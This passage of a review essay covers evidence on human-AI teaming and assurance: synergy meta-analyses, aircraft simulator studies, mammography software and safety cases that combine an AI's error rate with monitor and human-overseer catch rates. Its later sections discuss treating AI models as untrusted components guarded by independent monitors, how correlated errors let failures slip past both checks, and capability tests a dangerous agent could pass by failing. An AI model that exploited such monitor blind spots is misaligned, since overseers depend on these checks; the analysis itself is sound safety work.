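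Mission results can also conflict with the other measures. AIAA describes a reconnaissance drone whose operators care more about receiving its pictures than about getting it back. A flight that crashes after sending the pictures would count as a success for the mission but a failure for the aircraft, an outcome no airline could accept. Konaev and colleagues describe a subtler conflict in convoys where driverless trucks follow a crewed one. Researchers at RAND estimated that this arrangement would put 37% fewer soldiers at risk. The remaining soldiers would each have more to watch and decide, and people with heavier workloads are more likely to miss a machine's errors.

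A single score would hide these conflicts, so a buyer needs to see the measures separately and decide which failures matter most. For verification, AIAA similarly recommends comparing the safety gained from each check with its cost, which it calls "return on assurance", and managing known risks instead of trying to prove a system safe. This makes sense for a drone with nobody aboard, but much of the danger in an air taxi comes from hazards that nobody has identified, which a list of known risks leaves out. Neogi and colleagues would introduce new kinds of teams gradually, starting with work such as fighting wildfires, where the benefits could justify more risk, and watch for signs of trouble. Neogi also served on the AIAA task force, so the two papers are not entirely independent.

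### Whether designers can build trust in

Tate rejects the view, held by many engineers and executives, that developers should build trust into a system from the start. He argues that trust belongs to the people around the system, and that no known design method produces the right level of it in advance. He also criticises the word "transparency" because it suggests that everyone would see the same truth if they could see into the system clearly enough. In his view, explanations are useful when they help people rely on a system appropriately or give them more confidence in a specific claim about it.

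Supporters of transparent designs have a good practical argument. Konaev and colleagues imagine a soldier driving in a partly driverless convoy who needs to know what the other trucks will do if they meet an obstacle. The soldier can find out only if engineers have built a way to extract that information and express it in terms a driver understands. Engineers can make this a requirement, design for it and test it. The requirement may also affect which kind of AI they choose, since the most accurate models are often the hardest to explain.

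The experiments with the robotic mule give each side some support. Participants understood the robot best when it displayed its aim, its reasoning and the likely outcome. They trusted it less when it made mistakes, even with this extra information. Konaev and colleagues take this as a sign that reliability may matter more than transparency. But people should trust a robot less after it makes mistakes, so a display that kept their trust high would have been harmful. The result would count against transparency only if trust had fallen further than the mistakes justified.

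An Army study of soldiers in self-driving vehicles supports Tate more clearly. The researchers sorted the soldiers into four groups by personality, background and first impressions, and the groups reacted differently to the automation. They concluded that a change to the display might help some people and be unnecessary for others. A design that produces well-calibrated trust in one crew may therefore not do so in another.

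Tate's position is closer to that of Konaev and colleagues than his paper suggests. He quotes them as an example of talk about building trust into systems, but the passage describes other people's research, and they say that features meant to build trust are necessary but not sufficient. They want more research on trust itself, while Tate wants to replace general talk of trust with specific claims and evidence. The two proposals depend on each other, because Tate's approach requires research into what evidence helps a driver rely on a truck appropriately, and the features Konaev and colleagues discuss need to be tested to see whether they help drivers do this.

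For the convoy, engineers could add a display of each truck's next move and verify that the display is always correct. They would then have to watch soldiers use it, to see whether they intervene when a truck is about to make a mistake and not otherwise. If the trucks keep learning after delivery, their behaviour may change in ways the soldiers do not expect, and the engineers would have to repeat both tests.

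## How well human-machine teams perform in experiments

A crew that checks an automated planner's routes will catch some of its mistakes, but may also reject some good routes. To find out which effect is larger, researchers have to test the crew alone, the planner alone and the two together.

### Augmentation and synergy

Let P_human, P_machine and P_team be the average scores of the person alone, the machine alone and the team. Then

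augmentation = P_team − P_human

synergy = P_team − max(P_human, P_machine)

A team can have the first without the second. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, in which people looked for fake hotel reviews or classified pictures of birds:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team | Augmentation | Synergy |
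|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

The AI helped people a great deal with the hotel reviews, but they would have done even better by accepting its answer every time. Steyvers and Kumar (2024) point out in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that anyone can improve by accepting the answers of a more accurate AI, so augmentation does not show that the person contributes anything. The radiologist who got 70 scans right alone and 80 with the machine's help had an augmentation of ten points but a synergy of zero, because the machine alone also got 80.

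Augmentation is still the right measure when the law or safety requires a person to make the decision, since the machine can't then be used alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, note that a very inaccurate team can achieve synergy. If a person and a machine are each right 52% of the time on yes-or-no questions and together reach 54%, they have synergy but are little better than guessing. Researchers who report only whether a team achieved synergy also leave out how large the gain was, how much time and effort it took, and whether some groups of patients or customers did worse.

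### The 2026 meta-analysis

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combines the results of many experiments on generative AI in a meta-analysis that updates itself as new papers appear. AI agents search for papers, read them and extract the numbers. By 26 October 2026, they had screened 15,495 records and kept 420 peer-reviewed papers, which gave 1,955 effect sizes. Each effect size compares people working with AI to people working alone on one measure of performance.

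Some experiments measure accuracy and others measure minutes or marks, so the researchers convert every result to a common scale called Hedges' g:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂)/s

M₁ and M₂ are the average scores of the two groups, and s is the standard deviation of scores within the groups. J is a number just below 1 that corrects for overestimation of the difference in small experiments. With 20 people in each group, J is about 0.98. For measures such as errors, where lower is better, the researchers reverse the sign.

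| | Average g | 95% confidence interval | Effect sizes | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 0.53 | 0.45 to 0.61 | 1,955 | 451 |
| Synergy | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 | 171 | 54 |

On a test where scores have a standard deviation of 10 marks, a g of 0.53 means that people with AI score 5.3 marks more than people without it. A g of −0.35 means that the team scores 3.5 marks less than the better of the person and the AI working alone. Neither interval includes zero, so neither average is likely to be due to chance.

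The intervals describe the uncertainty about the average. The range of results a new team might get is much wider. An estimated 92.9% of the variation between results for augmentation, and 93.8% for synergy, came from real differences between experiments rather than from sampling error (the I² statistic). A hospital therefore can't assume that its own doctors will gain 0.53 from its software.

Most of the experiments did not measure the AI alone, so the two averages come largely from different experiments. The synergy result is less certain because it depends on only 54 experiments. Leaving out eight outliers weakened it to −0.20, which was still statistically significant. The augmentation figure is probably somewhat too high, because gains were larger in smaller experiments. This often happens when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished, although another standard test found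 no sign of missing studies.

The AI agents may also have made mistakes. A second AI from a different company rechecked samples of 30 papers. It agreed with 90% of the decisions based on abstracts and 83% of those based on full texts, and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers also checked equally small samples themselves, but they do not consider their checks a formal test of reliability.

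In experiments where the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, teams showed more augmentation (p = 0.005) and more synergy (p = 0.031). Vaccaro and colleagues call the finding exploratory because they tested many features of the experiments one at a time without correcting for the number of tests. With ten independent tests and no real effects, there would be a 40% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. Experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways. It is reasonable to think that dividing the work helps, since a person who handles only the parts she does better cannot overrule the machine on the rest. But the idea still needs to be tested in an experiment that assigns some teams to divide the work and others not to.

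### When the person is stronger

A 2024 meta-analysis by the same three researchers covered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. Every experiment measured the person, the AI and the team, so both averages came from the same experiments. Augmentation was 0.64 and synergy was −0.23, with an interval from −0.39 to −0.07. The two analyses share almost no studies, so the newer one is a fairly independent confirmation, although the same people designed both.

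The 2024 average combines two opposite results. Synergy was 0.46 when the person alone was better than the AI alone, and −0.54 when the AI was better. In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. This would explain why Cabrera's participants gained from the AI's advice on birds and fell short of the AI on hotel reviews. The difference could also arise if people give their own answers too much weight, which does less harm when those answers are good.

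Under either explanation, a person who keeps the final say is likely to lower the average score on tasks the machine already does better, and AI overtakes people on more tasks as it improves. Creative work may be an exception. In 2024, synergy was 0.19 for tasks such as writing text or making images and −0.27 for choices between fixed options. The difference was statistically significant, but the 0.19 could have been due to chance.

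### How much a team can gain from combining two answers

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, try to calculate when synergy is possible at all. (This is a different Guo from the one who defined reliance loss.) Their main theorem makes these assumptions:

- The question has two possible answers, and each partner gives an answer and a confidence level.
- A fixed rule turns these into the team's answer. The partners do not discuss the case or split it into parts.
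- Each partner receives a noisy signal about the right answer. The noise follows a normal distribution, and confidence depends on how far the signal is from the point where the partner would change its answer.

Under the theorem, some rule of this kind can beat the better partner if and only if the correlation ρ between the partners' errors is below a threshold ρ*. The correlation is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when the partners always make mistakes on the same cases. For two partners with the same accuracy a, not far above 50%, ρ* is roughly a.

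Correlated errors limit the gain because a team that chooses between two answers cannot be right when both are wrong. If the partners' error rates are e_H and e_M, the chance that both are wrong is

e_H × e_M + ρ√(e_H(1 − e_H) × e_M(1 − e_M))

If two partners are each right 80% of the time and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both are wrong is 0.04 + 0.16ρ. With uncorrelated errors, both are wrong on 4% of cases, so someone who always knew which partner to believe would be right 96% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on 12% of cases, and this maximum accuracy falls to 88%.

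Nobody knows which partner to believe, so a real team has to go by confidence. If confidence had nothing to do with accuracy, the team could only toss a coin when the partners disagreed, and it would be right 80% of the time at any correlation. The last column of this table shows how often the team would be right if it always followed the more confident partner, calculated from the standard version of the noisy-signal model:

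| Error correlation | Both wrong | Ceiling with perfect choice | Following the more confident partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 96% | 88.3% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 88% | 81.6% |
| 0.8 | 16.8% | 83.2% | 80.2% |

Even with a correlation of 0.5, the team gains less than two points, though a gain of eight is possible. When partners share much of the same evidence, a case that misleads one tends to be unclear to the other, so their confidence helps little when they disagree.

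The table also suggests that the theorem's threshold is too strict. Guo, Wu and Yiu put it at about 0.8 for partners with 80% accuracy, but in the standard model a small gain remains at every correlation below 1. Their more general formula gives 3.2 for the same partners, which is impossible for a correlation, though they say the formula is exact only near 50% accuracy. They also write that higher accuracy makes synergy harder, but a threshold roughly equal to the accuracy, a, would rise with accuracy and make synergy easier. For some very accurate partners, their lower limit on the size of the gain exceeds their upper limit. The formulas are therefore unreliable for predicting a particular team's gain.

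The general pattern holds up better in their data from 4,000 pairings of a person with an image classifier. Pairs below the threshold gained 4.2 percentage points over the better partner. Pairs above it gained 0.3 points (interval −0.2 to 0.8), which is consistent with no gain or a very small one. Gains were also larger when one partner's confidence was a much better guide than the other's to whether it was right. The third of pairs with the largest difference gained 5.8 points, and the third with the smallest gained 2.1.

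In these pairings, software combined the two answers. This may work better than showing people advice and letting them decide, provided each partner answers independently and reports its confidence accurately. Guo, Wu and Yiu warn that their results often do not apply to language models because the models are overconfident.

### Two aircraft simulator studies

In most of the pooled experiments, people choose an answer or produce some work, and the researchers score it. Operating a vehicle is different because the situation keeps changing while the person decides. Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues (2024), in *Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency*, studied this with 27 volunteers, nearly all with little or no flying experience. Each sat in a simulated aircraft that an AI pilot was flying and had to classify the ships in an area of sea quickly while keeping the aircraft out of range of enemy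 weapons.

Each volunteer flew eight missions, with four versions of the AI pilot at two levels of workload. The first version followed a search pattern but switched to any new course the person set. The second could refuse a new course, and gave no explanation when it did. The third used a control barrier function, a form of run time assurance, to steer the aircraft around enemy ships. The fourth proposed better search patterns for the person to accept or reject. The high-workload missions had 20 ships instead of ten, and the ships moved three times as fast.

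More ships meant more damage and longer missions. After each mission, the researchers asked the volunteers one question about the situation, such as how many enemy ships had appeared. The share of acceptable answers fell from 79% in the easier missions to 61% in the harder ones. The volunteers found the AI pilot that refused requests the most frustrating. Their trust was not significantly related to how well the missions went. In their conference slides, Agbeyibor and colleagues state that teamwork was positively correlated with mission success "on all scales", but the paper's statistics do not support so strong a claim.

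A companion paper, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues' *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, compares the first and third versions more closely. Run time assurance reduced damage, particularly in the harder missions, but made missions longer. In the harder missions, correct answers to the question about the situation also fell, from 19 out of 27 (70.3%) to 12 (44.4%), even though the volunteers looked at the control screen as much as before. But the examples in the paper show that the researchers asked different questions after the two kinds of mission. One was about the number of enemy ships and the other about which quarter of the area had the fewest ships, so the second question may have been harder.

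The safety filter sometimes failed when enemy ships came close together, because their danger zones could overlap so that no command satisfied every limit. The filter had no backup for this case and gave no warning, so the aircraft flew on into the danger zone. Volunteers who did not notice and steer away took damage. Human overseers are meant to catch this kind of failure, but there were too few cases to estimate how often they do.

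In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) tested how good and bad advice affects people in simulated combat. Each of the 28 participants, half of them military pilots, directed four uncrewed aircraft against enemy air defences from an F-16 simulator. In each of four missions, they decided whether each of five radar signals came from a real target or a decoy. Software combined the uncrewed aircraft's sensor data into a confidence score, and a score above 80% counted as a recommendation to attack. Participants could also inspect each aircraft's data themselves, and they learned after each decision whether it was right.

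The software's advice was good throughout one mission, bad throughout another, and changed partway through the other two. Participants rated their trust during the flight from 1 to 5. The average was 3.82 in missions that started with good advice and 2.37 in those that started with bad advice. Participants also followed the advice more often and identified more signals correctly in the missions that started with good advice.

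Trust did not change significantly when the advice changed partway through a mission, even though participants had just seen the results. This could be dangerous in a long mission, because a crew may keep following software that worked well at the start and then failed. However, each new mission seemed to reset people's trust, and participants had little time to adjust because the advice changed only for the last few of five signals.

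Participants who reported more trust in a questionnaire after a mission also identified more signals correctly (r = 0.41). Good advice raises both trust and performance, so this correlation does not show that trust improves performance. Participants' trust ratings during the flight did not correlate significantly with performance.

Neither study measured the machine alone, so neither can show synergy. The combat study comes close to measuring it in one mission, where software that followed its own good advice throughout would have identified all five signals correctly. The participants could at best have matched that result.

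### Rare failures and short experiments

Most of these experiments measure average performance, but people often oversee machines to prevent rare disasters. Suppose a payment agent working alone makes 1,000 small errors and ten serious ones in 100,000 payments. Adding a human reviewer cuts the serious errors to two but raises the small ones to 1,500, because she wrongly changes some correct payments. The agent alone is right on 98.99% of payments and the team on 98.5%, so synergy is negative. But if a small error costs £100 and a serious one £1 million, the errors cost £10.1 million without the reviewer and £2.15 million with her.

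Vaccaro and colleagues make the same point about radiology and bail decisions, and recommend measures that account for how much harm each kind of error does. A negative average for synergy is therefore a good reason to remove people from routine decisions where all errors are about equally harmful, but a much weaker reason to remove them where a few errors are disastrous. It also doesn't show that people catch the disastrous errors.

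Experiments are usually too short to show how well people work with a machine after practice, or how they handle its rare failures. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis. The typical study had one session, no practice and a median of 30 decisions, and did not tell participants which of their answers were right. If a machine fails seriously once in 10,000 decisions, an experiment with 1,000 participants making 30 decisions each would include about three failures. Researchers can add more failures, but that would probably make participants more alert than they would be at work.

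Short experiments may also underestimate teams, because people get little chance to learn where the machine is weak. Only ten of the 74 papers included conditions with feedback on results. When people had both feedback and explanations from the AI, synergy tended to be positive, with a g of 0.30 and an interval from −0.18 to 0.48. When they had explanations without feedback, g was −0.31, with an interval from −0.48 to −0.11. None of the studies directly compared feedback with no feedback, so the difference may have another cause. Feedback is also least available where oversight matters most, because reviewers there almost never see a serious failure they could learn from.

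### Computer-aided mammography

Computer-aided detection, which marks suspicious areas on a breast X-ray for a radiologist to check, is Tate's example of software that did well in controlled experiments but poorly in practice. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography with and without Computer-aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) measured how well it worked in ordinary American clinics, where radiologists used it for most screening at a cost of about $400 million a year. The study compared 495,818 readings made with the software to 129,807 made without it.

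*Computer-Aided Detection did not improve Digital Screening Mammography's Diagnostic Accuracy* (Radiology Monthly, 2015) reports that radiologists caught 85.3% of breast cancers with computer-aided detection software and 87.3% without it. The study covered mammogram readings by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities between 2003 and 2009. Of the women screened, 3,159 were diagnosed with breast cancer within a year. If the cancers were spread evenly over the readings, chance could explain the difference in detection rates, but the data would rule out an improvement of more than about one percentage point with the software.

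The study was not a randomised trial, so the women or clinics in the two groups may have differed. But some radiologists read X-rays both with and without the software, which allows a fairer comparison. England and Jiang (2015), in *Computer-aided detection not associated with improved accuracy in digital screening mammography*, report that these radiologists caught a smaller share of cancers when they used the software. The one apparent gain, according to The ASCO Post, was in finding ductal carcinoma in situ, a very early form of breast cancer. It is unclear how much this benefited women, because some of these growths never become dangerous.

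The rarity of cancer in screening may explain part of the gap between laboratory and clinical results. Only about one reading in 200 involved a cancer, so most marks were probably false alarms, and radiologists may have learned to dismiss them, as drivers do. In experiments, cancers usually make up a far larger share of readings.

The software is old, and current systems read X-rays much more accurately, so these figures do not show how well radiologists would do with a modern one. But newer AI can also fail to help doctors in routine care. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2023 randomised trial in which AI assistance during routine colonoscopies did not help doctors detect more growths.

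Joshua Fenton, a family doctor and researcher, argued in *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD* that society should not invest widely in a new medical technology until large studies show that it works in practice. This is good advice for cancer screening, where cancers are common enough to count, but it is harder to follow for very rare failures. If a failure happened once in 100,000 readings, even Lehman's study would have recorded only about five cases with the software and one without it, too few to show whether the software made a difference.

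## Combining the evidence in an assurance case

When failures are too rare to count in trials, the people who approve a system have to combine evidence from proofs, tests and user experiments. An assurance case is the argument that connects this evidence to their decision. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, traces the idea to disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Engineers now use assurance cases, usually called "safety cases", for railways, cars, aircraft and medical devices.

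### An assurance case for an inspection drone

Suppose a company wants to use a drone to photograph the undersides of road bridges and look for cracks. Software proposes each manoeuvre, such as flying to the next girder. A monitor compares the proposal with measured distances to people, vehicles and the bridge, and blocks it if it looks unsafe. An operator on the ground watches the drone and can make it stop and hover.

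The top claim is that the drone is safe enough for routine bridge inspections. This is too vague to argue about. Hawkins uses the example of an insulin pump, and before arguing that it is "adequately safe for routine use" he defines which pump he means, what counts as routine use and what "adequately safe" requires. The drone company could do the same:

- The drone is one particular model with one version of the software.
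- A routine inspection takes place in daylight, in wind below 8 m/s, with the public at least 30 metres away and one operator for each drone.
- "Safe enough" means that the drone carries out no more than 0.5 unsafe manoeuvres per 10,000 on average. An unsafe manoeuvre is one that brings it dangerously close to a person, a vehicle or the bridge.

The company then divides the top claim into smaller ones that it can support with evidence:

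| Part | Subclaim | Evidence | A doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight software | It proposes at most one unsafe manoeuvre in 1,000 | Test flights and simulations | None of the test bridges had loose cables |
| Monitor | It stops at least 90% of unsafe proposals | A proof of its stopping rule, and flights with deliberate faults | Wet steel may cause wrong distance readings |
| Operator's reliance | Operators use the drone only in the stated conditions, and do not interrupt it when it is flying safely | Flight logs, and reliance rates from trials | The volunteers in the trials knew that researchers were watching |
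| Oversight | The operator stops at least 80% of the unsafe manoeuvres that the monitor lets through | Tests with planted errors, and timed tests of the stop button | The planted errors may have been easy to spot |

To address a doubt, the company could test the drone on a bridge with loose cables, fit a sensor that detects them, or exclude such bridges from the conditions of use. The last option avoids further drone tests and a new sensor, but the operator then has to recognise loose cables before the flight, and the company needs evidence that operators do.

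The top claim may be false even if all four subclaims are true. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) recommend in *Assurance 2.0* that each step be deductive where possible, so that the parent claim must be true if its subclaims are. The drone's case is not deductive, because a gust could push the drone into a girder during a manoeuvre that was safe when the software proposed it, and a drone whose motor fails can fall on somebody. The company therefore needs further claims about gusts and motors, and evidence that its list of dangers is complete.

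Tate describes testing, verification and validation as the source of the evidence an assurance case needs. On this view, a test plan should start from the claims and the doubts about them. Another thousand flights in an open field would add little to the drone's case, because the doubts concern cables, wet steel and operators who know they are being watched.

Each decision also needs its own case. Approving a first flight on a closed test range requires much less evidence than approving a flight over a public road. Tate adds that specialists can argue separately about the safety, security and performance of a toaster, but these are too closely linked in an autonomous system. For example, an attacker who alters the drone's distance readings also disables its monitor, so the safety argument depends on the security argument.

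### The combined risk

Let p be the probability that the software proposes an unsafe manoeuvre. The monitor stops a share m of these, so the probability that an unsafe proposal occurs and gets past the monitor is p × (1 − m). The operator then stops a share h of the ones that remain, which leaves

combined risk = p × (1 − m) × (1 − h)

If 10 of the drone's 10,000 proposed manoeuvres are unsafe, a monitor that stops 90% of them lets one through. An operator who stops 80% of the unsafe proposals the monitor misses leaves an average of 0.2, which is within the company's safety limit of 0.5. But the proposals the monitor misses may also be harder for the operator to recognise as unsafe. If the operator stops only 20% of them, an average of 0.8 remain, which exceeds the limit.

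The formula is correct in both cases. The usual mistake is to measure h on the wrong errors. Suppose the company tests the monitor and the operator separately on the same 1,000 unsafe proposals:

| | Operator stops | Operator misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor stops | 780 | 120 | 900 |
| Monitor misses | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Of 1,000 unsafe proposals, the monitor catches 90% and the operator catches 80%. In fact, 80 get past both, compared with the 20 expected from multiplying the two miss rates. The separate scores are consistent with any number from 0 to 100, so they show only that the drone would carry out between 0 and 1 unsafe manoeuvres per 10,000.

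The errors overlap partly because a thin cable in poor light is hard for both a laser sensor and a human eye to detect. Shared equipment also contributes. If the monitor and the operator's display use the same position estimate, one fault can cause errors in both. Suppose such a fault causes only one in a hundred unsafe proposals, and that these always get past both checks. The average would rise from 0.2 to about 0.3 unsafe manoeuvres per 10,000.

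The operator's detection rate can also change when the company improves the monitor. With a monitor that stops 95% of unsafe proposals, the operator would have to act only about once in 20,000 manoeuvres. If her attention drifted and her detection rate fell to 50%, the drone would carry out 0.25 unsafe manoeuvres per 10,000, slightly more than with the worse monitor.

To measure h properly, the company has to test operators on errors that the monitor misses. These occur once per 10,000 manoeuvres, so collecting 50 of them would take about 500,000 manoeuvres. Planting such errors in a simulator is much faster. The company could also test the whole arrangement directly. By the 3/r rule, 60,000 manoeuvres with none unsafe would support the limit of 0.5 per 10,000 with 95% confidence. That is feasible for a drone that makes hundreds of manoeuvres a day, as long as the software stays the same.

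### A proof about a pilot and a software co-pilot

A NASA-sponsored Collins Aerospace project shows how a person can become part of a formal argument. In *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021) describe a software co-pilot for an air taxi. Tall buildings can disturb GPS, so the co-pilot compares the GPS position with those from a laser sensor and a motion sensor. It treats a sensor as reliable if its position roughly agrees with at least one of the others. When the sensor in use becomes unreliable, the co-pilot alerts the pilot. The aircraft changes sensors only if the pilot agrees and another reliable sensor is available.

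The researchers used software to prove that if the co-pilot and the pilot behave as specified, the team has nine properties. One is that the sensor does not change when the pilot disagrees with the alert. Another is that the aircraft uses an unreliable sensor only if the pilot disagreed, the sensor has just become unreliable, or no reliable one was available a moment earlier.

Some of the nine are less impressive than they sound. Three state that there can never be exactly one reliable sensor, which is true by definition because a sensor counts as reliable only if it agrees with another. A fourth is that the pilot responds to alerts, which the researchers had already assumed in their description of the pilot.

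Bhattacharyya and colleagues state that the proof depends on two conditions: the co-pilot's program has to meet its requirements, and the pilot has to behave as expected. They examined the first condition by translating the program into a form that a model checker could search and running 50 checks. The work as a whole exposed nine errors, five of them in the co-pilot's design. In one of these, the co-pilot did not check that a new sensor was reliable before recommending it. They also found that a wrongly declared variable had allowed the checker to prove properties that should have failed. The program did not fully match the requirements either, because they used the concept of a "recommended sensor" and the program had no such concept.

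*Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues, 2025) models a pilot who does not respond to an alert, because nobody can prove that a pilot will. Two requirements failed, the first being that the pilot responds. For the second, the software produced a two-step counterexample in which the aircraft keeps using an unreliable sensor, although a reliable one is available, because the pilot has neither agreed nor disagreed.

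In simulation, Ganeriwala and colleagues let the co-pilot switch sensors by itself if the pilot did not respond within five seconds and the error was in the range that always triggers an alert. This reduces reliance on the pilot but increases reliance on the co-pilot's ability to identify the faulty sensor, and two sensors that agree can both be wrong.

Davis reports in *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* that the project also proved each requirement for a co-pilot that learned how early the pilot wanted a warning. According to CRUSER's *Beyond Human Error*, an undated page from a research consortium at the US Naval Postgraduate School, no current method links goals for a whole system to requirements that engineers can verify, particularly for human-machine teams. The Collins project made such a link for two situations, a faulty sensor and an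 aborted landing. An assurance case for an air taxi would have to cover many more situations and need experiments with pilots to measure how often they respond in time.

### Keeping the case up to date

An assurance case describes a system at one moment. If the drone company updates the flight software, its evidence about unsafe proposals may no longer apply, and someone has to work out which other claims the change affects. Engineers mostly do this by hand, which is slow and leads to mistakes.

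*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for updating the assurance case throughout a system's life. Its example is a robot that measures radiation at four points in a nuclear store. A safety controller slows the robot above one radiation level and stops it above a higher one, where it waits for people to retrieve it. In both situations the controller ignores the operator's commands, so that nobody can override it and drive the robot into danger.

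The method has three phases:

1. Before use, engineers verify a model of the robot. Whenever they save a change to the list of properties, a program runs the checks again and rewrites that part of the assurance case, with one claim for each property and the result beside it.
2. During use, monitors watch the assumptions behind the claims. If one fails, or if confidence in a claim falls below a threshold such as 0.95, the software reopens the claim for review.
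3. After a change to the robot, software sorts the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. Engineers then renew the evidence, taking account of its cost and the importance of each claim to safety.

Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the first phase. In that phase, the automatic updates cover only one of their two verification tools, and engineers still add the links for later monitoring by hand.

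Automatic updates prevent copying errors and stale results, but they also copy any mistake in a property. In its English version, one of the robot's properties guarantees that warning-level radiation always triggers the cautious mode. The formula beside it requires only that the robot is in cautious mode at some point while radiation is at the warning level. A robot that ignored nine warnings and slowed down at the tenth would satisfy the formula. A separate check covers much of this gap by requiring the right speed after each radiation reading, but a regulator who read only the English version of the first property would overestimate what the result established.

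### Whether assurance cases invite confirmation bias

The people who write an assurance case usually want the system to be approved. The engineer Nancy Leveson argues that safety cases start from the conclusion that the system is safe, and so encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion and overlook evidence against it. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms of safety cases but accept that this one is credible.

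The Nimrod, a British military aircraft, is the best-known example. After one was lost in Afghanistan in 2006, Charles Haddon-Cave led an inquiry that examined its safety case. Hawkins recounts that Haddon-Cave found the safety case "riddled with errors" and that it "missed the key dangers". He concluded that preparing it with proper care would have prevented the loss. This supports the critics, since an official safety case had given false reassurance, but it also suggests that a good one would have been worth having.

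A message on a system safety mailing list, headed *NYTimes* after the newspaper article it discusses, argues that independent reviewers suffer from the same bias. As a remedy, its author prefers detailed rules based on past accidents. Such rules work well for familiar machines but are harder to write for air taxis or AI agents, because many of the accidents regulators would learn from have not happened yet.

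Bloomfield and Rushby respond by making the search for objections part of the case. They call a reason to doubt an argument a defeater, and distinguish two kinds. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a record of the drone hitting a cable. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence does not support the claim, for example because all the flights took place on dry days. The developers of the case must search for both kinds, record them, and either answer each one or change the system. They may leave a doubt open only if they have examined it and decided that it does not change the conclusion.

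They also want authors to ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. If e is the evidence and c is the claim, one measure of the evidence's weight is

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

where P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. Suppose the company claims that the drone is safe in wind up to 8 m/s, and its evidence is 200 flights without an incident. If all the flights took place in calm weather, this result would be likely whether or not the claim was true, with probabilities of perhaps 0.99 and 0.95. The weight is 0.04/1.94, or 0.02, so the flights are almost worthless as evidence for this claim. If they took place in strong wind, an unsafe drone might have only a 10% chance of completing them all, and the weight would be 0.89/1.09, or 0.82.

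Such probabilities are guesses, and Bloomfield and Rushby do not usually recommend putting numbers on them. The question is still useful because it makes an author notice that 200 calm flights provide no evidence about wind. A later paper on the method, *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), adds that no single measurement can express how much confidence a case deserves. The drone's combined risk of 0.2, for example, leaves out the doubt about loose cables.

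The most demanding part of the reply is the countercase, a complete argument that the top claim is false. Someone would have to argue as persuasively as possible that the drone will injure a person, perhaps because a child slips past the barrier while the operator has the sun in her eyes. Hawkins proposes a similar method that requires authors to stop after each level of the argument and look for challenges before they continue, while the design is still easy to change.

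These methods deal with the bias only if the people looking for defeaters want to find them. An engineer with a deadline can list ten weak objections, answer them all and leave out the serious one. A company could reduce this risk by giving the countercase to a separate team and rewarding that team for the problems it finds. Hawkins, like Bloomfield and Rushby, offers reasoning and worked examples as support, so researchers still need to test whether authors who use these methods overlook fewer dangers.

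### Guarding an AI component or improving it

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* that testing alone cannot make a system dependable. Engineers also have to know how it works, how it fails and why it has the properties that safety requires. They can know this about traditional software but not about a large neural network. Bloomfield and Rushby would therefore treat the network as an untrusted component, put independent checks around it, and design the whole system so that no single failure can cause an accident. They call this the safe use of AI, as opposed to trying to make safe AI.

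The approach works best when checking an action is much simpler than choosing it. A guard that keeps an aircraft inside a permitted area needs only the aircraft's position and a map. The drone's monitor is harder to build because it has to recognise people, which may require a neural network. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this and recommend that such a guard differ from the main system, so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes. But the company would then need to measure how often both still make the same mistake.

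General-purpose AI agents are the hardest case. When an agent writes a report or runs a customer's account, nobody can specify in advance exactly what a correct result looks like, so there may be no simple way to check it. Bloomfield and Rushby still want external checks, using other AI systems where necessary. They consider alignment, or making opaque AI models themselves behave as people intend, an intractable problem and urge developers to stop relying on it.

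Given the combined-risk formula, this seems to go too far. Halving p, the rate at which an AI proposes unsafe actions, reduces the risk as much as halving the share that a monitor misses, provided the monitor still catches the same proportion of unsafe actions. The better argument for guards, also used for run time assurance, is that a simple guard is easier to verify than a neural network. But guards can fail, and then how much harm follows depends on the AI's own behaviour.

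### Assurance claims about AI models

"Model cards" describe an AI model itself. Bloomfield and Rushby want regulators to encourage extending them with assurance cases for the whole system in which a company uses the model. A developer who claims that an AI agent is very unlikely to cause serious harm might argue partly that the agent is not capable enough to do so, and partly that safeguards would stop it.

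The evidence for limited capability might be that the agent failed a set of difficult tasks. An undercutting defeater would be that a more dangerous agent could have failed them too, for example because the testers gave it too little time or poor tools.

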